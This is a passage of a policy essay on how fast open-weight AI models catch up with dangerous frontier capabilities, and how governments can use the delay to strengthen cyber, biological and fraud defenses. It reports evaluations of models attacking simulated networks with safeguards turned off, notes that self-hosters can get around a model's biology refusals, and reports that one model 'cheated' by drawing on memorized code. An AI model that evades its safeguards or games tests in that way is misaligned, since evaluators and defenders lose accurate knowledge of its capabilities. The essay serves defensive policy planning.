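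American developers will have to keep releasing good models, because companies will compare each Chinese release with the American models available that month. According to the House committees, state funds and subsidized computing are helping Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. An American subsidy that ended after a year or two would probably leave the United States no better off than before. Europe has the same problem and is further behind. The Centre for Future Generations wants the EU to direct some of its roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing to European open-weight developers, but it estimates that models from Mistral, the leading European developer, are 6 to 12 months behind and says they cost more per token.

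Subsidies do nothing to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, and a strong American open-weight model is as useful to a criminal as a Chinese one. But a government that pays for a developer's computing can require, by contract, a worst-case test before publication. It could then gain experience with such tests before Congress agrees on a license, although the requirement would bind only developers who want the money.

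### Shared international testing

Testers don't need a foreign developer's cooperation to examine a model once its weights are public. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills in July, the same month the model came out. Testing at this stage gives defenders a quick warning, but it comes too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

Testing before publication requires the developer's own government to take part, and countries do not agree on a standard. For example, according to the Centre for Future Generations, OpenAI delayed its open-weight release for more safety tests, while DeepSeek and Alibaba published comparable models without presenting equivalent evaluations. If one company withholds a model because it considers it too dangerous, another company can still publish a similar one.

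Ten governments and bodies, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 and have run joint tests to make their methods comparable. China was not a founding member, and including it would mean overcoming suspicion on both sides. A detailed test of cyberattack skills reveals what the testers know about attacks, and few developers would send unpublished weights to a rival's government.

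Countries could avoid both problems by testing only their own developers' models, under a standard that specifies the type and difficulty of the tasks but not the tasks themselves. They would exchange the results before a model is published. Such an agreement would be unusually easy to check for open-weight models, because any member could download a published model, alter it as an attacker would and run its own tests. A government that had reported a dangerous model as harmless would risk being found out within weeks.

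The Centre for Future Generations suggests that safety institutes lead in setting the thresholds. It points to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific board regularly reviews how new technology affects the Chemical Weapons Convention. Shared thresholds would also give developers less reason to move, since they would face a similar test in every member country. The thresholds would not bind a country that stayed outside, so an American regulator judging a domestic release would still have to count that country's models among those attackers can already get.

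## Preparing for capabilities that a license only delays

If an equivalent model is coming from abroad, refusing a domestic release only delays when anyone can download a model with the same capability. Defenders may still be able to use the extra time, so before making a developer wait, a regulator should estimate how much time a license would gain.

### Calculating the delay

The estimate needs three dates, each counted in months from the capability's first appearance in a closed frontier model:

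- *d* is when the domestic developer would publish without a license.
- *a* is when the developer may publish with one.
- *f* is when an equivalent foreign open-weight model appears.

People can download the capability as soon as either model comes out, so the earlier date counts:

*delay gained = min(a, f) − min(d, f)*

Suppose a domestic developer could release a model in month 4 (d = 4), licensing would hold it until month 6 (a = 6), and a foreign model with the same capability comes out in month 5 (f = 5). Licensing then delays public access to the capability by one month and the developer's release by two. If the foreign model comes out in month 3, licensing doesn't delay public access at all, but the developer still waits two months.

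| Foreign model appears | Capability public without a license | Capability public with a license | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 3 | Month 3 | None |
| Month 5 | Month 4 | Month 5 | 1 month |
| Month 12 | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months |

Refusing a model has the same effect as a very late *a*. If f = 5, refusing it gains one month, no more than approving it in month 6 would. A license should therefore let a developer reapply as soon as an equivalent foreign model is public.

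The regulator will not know *f* in advance, so it is safer to calculate the gain for each plausible date and then average the gains than to put the average date into the formula. If the three dates in the table are equally likely, the average gain is one month, but putting the average date of 6.7 months into the formula gives two months.

The formula also leaves out the wait before the capability fits consumer hardware. Suppose developers need another six months to distill it into a model for a laptop. In the first example, the laptop version appears in month 11 instead of month 10. The license still adds only one month, but defenders have 11 months to prepare for attackers limited to laptops. That total matters more for planning than the month the license adds.

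Another omission is that *f* may depend on the license. Foreign developers can fine-tune a published American model or train on its answers, so withholding American models could delay foreign ones too. Theft would have the opposite effect, because a leaked copy is equivalent to an early foreign release.

### Why the largest developers usually get there first

Defenders can prepare only if someone they can talk to has the capability before attackers do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this is usually the case. They describe the performance of a model as the result of two conversions:

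*money → training compute → performance*

Cheaper chips provide more compute for the same money, and better algorithms get more performance from the same compute. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of such improvements. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so every developer, including the richest, can build more capable models.

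Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill costs $900 million today and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. A company with a budget of $1 billion can train the model now. A company with $100 million will be able to train it in two years, and a group with $1 million in a little over six. But in two years $1 billion will buy nine times as much training as it does today, so the first company will probably have found new skills, some of them also dangerous.

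Pilz and colleagues add that leading developers have tended to increase their spending faster than others and keep their best methods private, which widens their lead. They conclude that overseeing a few large developers can address the most severe risks for a time. They also suggest using the leaders' stronger models to defend against weaker ones that have spread.

They mention two exceptions to the pattern. The first is a performance ceiling, beyond which better models are no more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains little by improving them and everyone else catches up. The second is a specialized model that needs little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. A dangerous biological design tool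 could therefore come from a small laboratory that regulators of large developers aren't watching.

The events of 2026 fit the first half of the argument well. The largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen came from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the best-funded developers, and both kept the weights private. The second half describes a slower process than the current one. In the example, the group with $1 million waits six years because it has to train the model itself. If another developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model, the group can download them the same day. Pilz and colleagues recognize this exception.

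Open-weight models close to the frontier therefore shorten the interval from years to the four to seven months that AISI measured for cyber. The leaders keep their advantage, but defenders who rely on it have to act within months. The companies that publish such models also invest heavily, and several are in China, so supervising only the domestic leaders gives a warning but no control over when the interval ends.

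### Using the interval to adapt

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should treat this interval as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She accepts that AI may soon make very destructive attacks easier, that some people will attempt them and that society is not ready, but she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to keep capable models from attackers indefinitely.

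Toner's main reason is the same fall in costs that makes a fixed compute threshold less effective. A policy to contain one dangerous skill has to cover more people every year, while a policy aimed at the frontier can focus on the few largest computing clusters. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

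The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. Controlling them has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was feasible partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Published weights that fit on a home computer have no such bottleneck.

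*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes adaptation as a complement to controls on development and release. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. This definition helps regulators separate the question of how many people can get a model from the question of how much damage they can do with it, which debates about licensing often combine.

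Toner supports limited measures that postpone wide access to dangerous capabilities, and better forecasts of those capabilities so that defenders can start earlier. A license that delays publication by a few months fits her strategy if the government uses those months to work on defense. She admits that the strategy may fail if several threats arrive at once, if a new technique suddenly makes already published models better at hacking, or if essential services change too slowly.

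The delay is most likely to be too short in biology. When Dario Amodei argued in July that defenses against an engineered virus would take years, Anthropic's post gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The US authorized its first vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and then needed many more months to vaccinate most adults. That was exceptionally fast, but it still took longer than open-weight models now need to catch up in cyber capabilities.

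The value of an extra month depends on how long the defense takes. If a repair program needs five months, a license that lengthens the interval from four months to five lets defenders finish in time. If a vaccine program needs 36 months, the same license shortens the unprotected period from 32 months to 31. The objection is therefore a strong argument against relying on a short delay in biology. It is also a reason to start the slow defenses before any model has the dangerous skill, since they are useful whichever model appears first.

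Toner thought the interval for one biological skill had already begun. OpenAI had written that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of helping novices create known threats, and she considered this forecast clear enough to act on. The mid-2025 laboratory trial found a much smaller benefit to novices than experts had predicted, so the warning may have come early. Acting on a warning that turns out to be wrong costs some money, but most of the resulting defenses also help against natural epidemics.

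### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's testers worried most about the model's ability to turn software flaws into complete attacks. The British government's testers at AISI confirmed much of this in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps.

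About 50 organizations got access first, most of which build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. They included the network company Cisco, at least one bank, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

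**What they repaired.** By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results:

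| Serious flaws in open-source software, to 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Flaws from that group that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that proved real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers, including some unchecked ones | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

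Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic points out that the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun and that its count misses some patches. But it also describes a bottleneck among maintainers, many of whom are volunteers who already receive large numbers of poor AI-written reports. Some asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. These figures come from the company that sells the model, although the low number of patches does little to promote it.

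Companies that own their code can fix it faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. But a patch protects users only after they install it, and attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models similar to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Claims that an open-weight model had caught up began almost at once. SecureWorld's *Alert* declared in its headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but in AISI's broader tests GLM-5.2 performed on par with closed models from before Mythos. Kimi K3 came closer to Mythos in July.

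Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company tested the model with selected security partners during that time and then published the weights. The two weeks ended on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic later put the two models in the same class, and by that comparison an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview's class in less than five months.

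Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but did not match it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding planted flaws, Irregular found that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. The model may therefore do worse on private software it has never seen.

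Even on a generous estimate of the interval, most defenders are left out. About 200 organizations had access to Mythos Preview by June, while Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need tools this capable. Those without access benefited only when they installed software that a partner had repaired. Zhipu's pause was much too short for repairs, since writing a patch takes two weeks on average and installing it takes more time.

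A government that requires a staged release should therefore judge it by the number of repairs users have installed. Finding more flaws than maintainers can handle does little good. Some of the money for finding flaws might be better spent on people who check reports and write patches. Anthropic has begun to fund this work through a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a program that supports open-source maintainers.

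### What to prepare, and who would do it

The defenses below work whether an attacker uses a closed model, a rented server or a private laptop. They differ in how soon they can help.

| Danger | What can start now | What takes longer | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Disconnecting exposed systems, faster patching, tested backups | Replacing old equipment, rewriting unsafe software | Software makers, network operators, governments that fund shared software |
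| Biology | Screening of DNA orders, stocks of protective equipment | Vaccines and drugs against whole families of viruses, disease monitoring | DNA suppliers, health agencies, drug companies |
| Fraud | Checks on unusual payments, calls back to known numbers | Reliable statistics, replacement of weak identity checks | Banks, telephone companies, employers, police |

Preparing for cyberattacks has become more urgent since GLM-5.3. On 1 December, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with modern protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

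The result does not show that these models can break into well-defended companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and an important Windows protection was off. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open-weight models to have comparable skills during 2027.

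The NCSC advises organizations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It recommends that they take unnecessary systems off the internet, patch flaws within hours, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and practice recovering from an attack. It also recommends replacing or disconnecting internet-facing systems that they cannot patch or monitor, and assuming until then that attackers may already be inside. Replacing or disconnecting these systems is expensive for hospitals and factories. A security commentator quoted by SecureWorld expects cheap open-weight tools to do the most damage to such equipment, including old cameras, door locks and heating controls, because owners often don't know what they have and seldom update it.

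Large companies can do most of this themselves. Small hospitals, water utilities and local governments will probably need money and staff from the state. Toner suggests a large training program for operators of critical infrastructure and plans for restoring the economy after a major attack. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments also pay leading developers to build defensive tools. Some of these tools would need legal permission to act inside sensitive networks without waiting for a person.

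Biological defenses should not depend on models refusing to answer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American reference models did, and people who run it themselves can get around its blocks.

An attacker still needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check the requested sequences and the customer's identity, and governments can control some laboratory equipment. These measures are quicker than developing a vaccine. They work only if nearly all suppliers take part, because otherwise a buyer can split an order among several suppliers or use one that does not check. A government could first make screening a condition of its research grants and then require it of every supplier.

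The slower measures are developing drugs that act against many viruses, building factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and monitoring for unusual outbreaks. Toner lists similar measures but stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert. Stockpiling masks and other protective equipment falls between the faster and slower measures. This equipment can't stop an attack, but it would reduce infections while scientists worked on a vaccine.

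A license on frontier models would do little to delay **fraud** because a small model on a laptop can already write a convincing message in someone's name. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated scams are well documented but that systematic data on how common and harmful they are remain limited. Police and banks should therefore start by recording cases in a common format, or nobody will be able to tell whether a new model has made fraud worse.

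Payment checks can help prevent fraud even if no one identifies the model used. In one case from Project Glasswing, an attacker took over a bank customer's email account and made fake telephone calls to arrange a transfer of $1.5 million. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer. A simpler rule might have worked too, such as calling the customer back on a number already on file and holding large payments to new recipients for a day. Employers could apply the same rule to requests that appear to come from a senior manager.

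### Signs that the interval is closing

In cyber, the most useful sign of how much time is left to prepare is how reliably an open-weight model completes a whole attack. Kimi K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated company network, so an attacker can't count on it, but at open-weight prices many could afford ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI already conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it initial access. An open-weight model that completed the same network in most runs, or Zero Energy even once, would show that the time to prepare for that kind of attack was nearly over.

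A developer's precautions are another sign. When Zhipu held back GLM-5.3, defenders learned two weeks ahead that a stronger open-weight model was coming. Regulators should also watch for large published collections of a frontier model's answers, which make distillation easier. For models that run at home, the clearest sign would be a compressed model that runs on one graphics card and matches the cyber results of a model that now needs a data center.

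In biology, the sign to look for is a new laboratory trial in which an AI model clearly helps novices. Such trials take months to organize, so a government that starts one only after an open-weight model causes concern will get the result too late. It could instead repeat the trial on each new generation of closed models. A rise in suspicious orders at DNA suppliers would also be a warning, but the government would see it only if the suppliers shared their records.

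Defenders' data on flaws and attacks matter as much as the models' test scores. If the number of known but unrepaired flaws keeps growing, or attackers begin to exploit new patches within hours, defenders have less time than the lag suggests. A government can decide in advance how to respond to each sign. For example, once an open-weight model completes AISI's company network test in five of ten runs, utilities could have 30 days to disconnect any internet-facing system they cannot patch.
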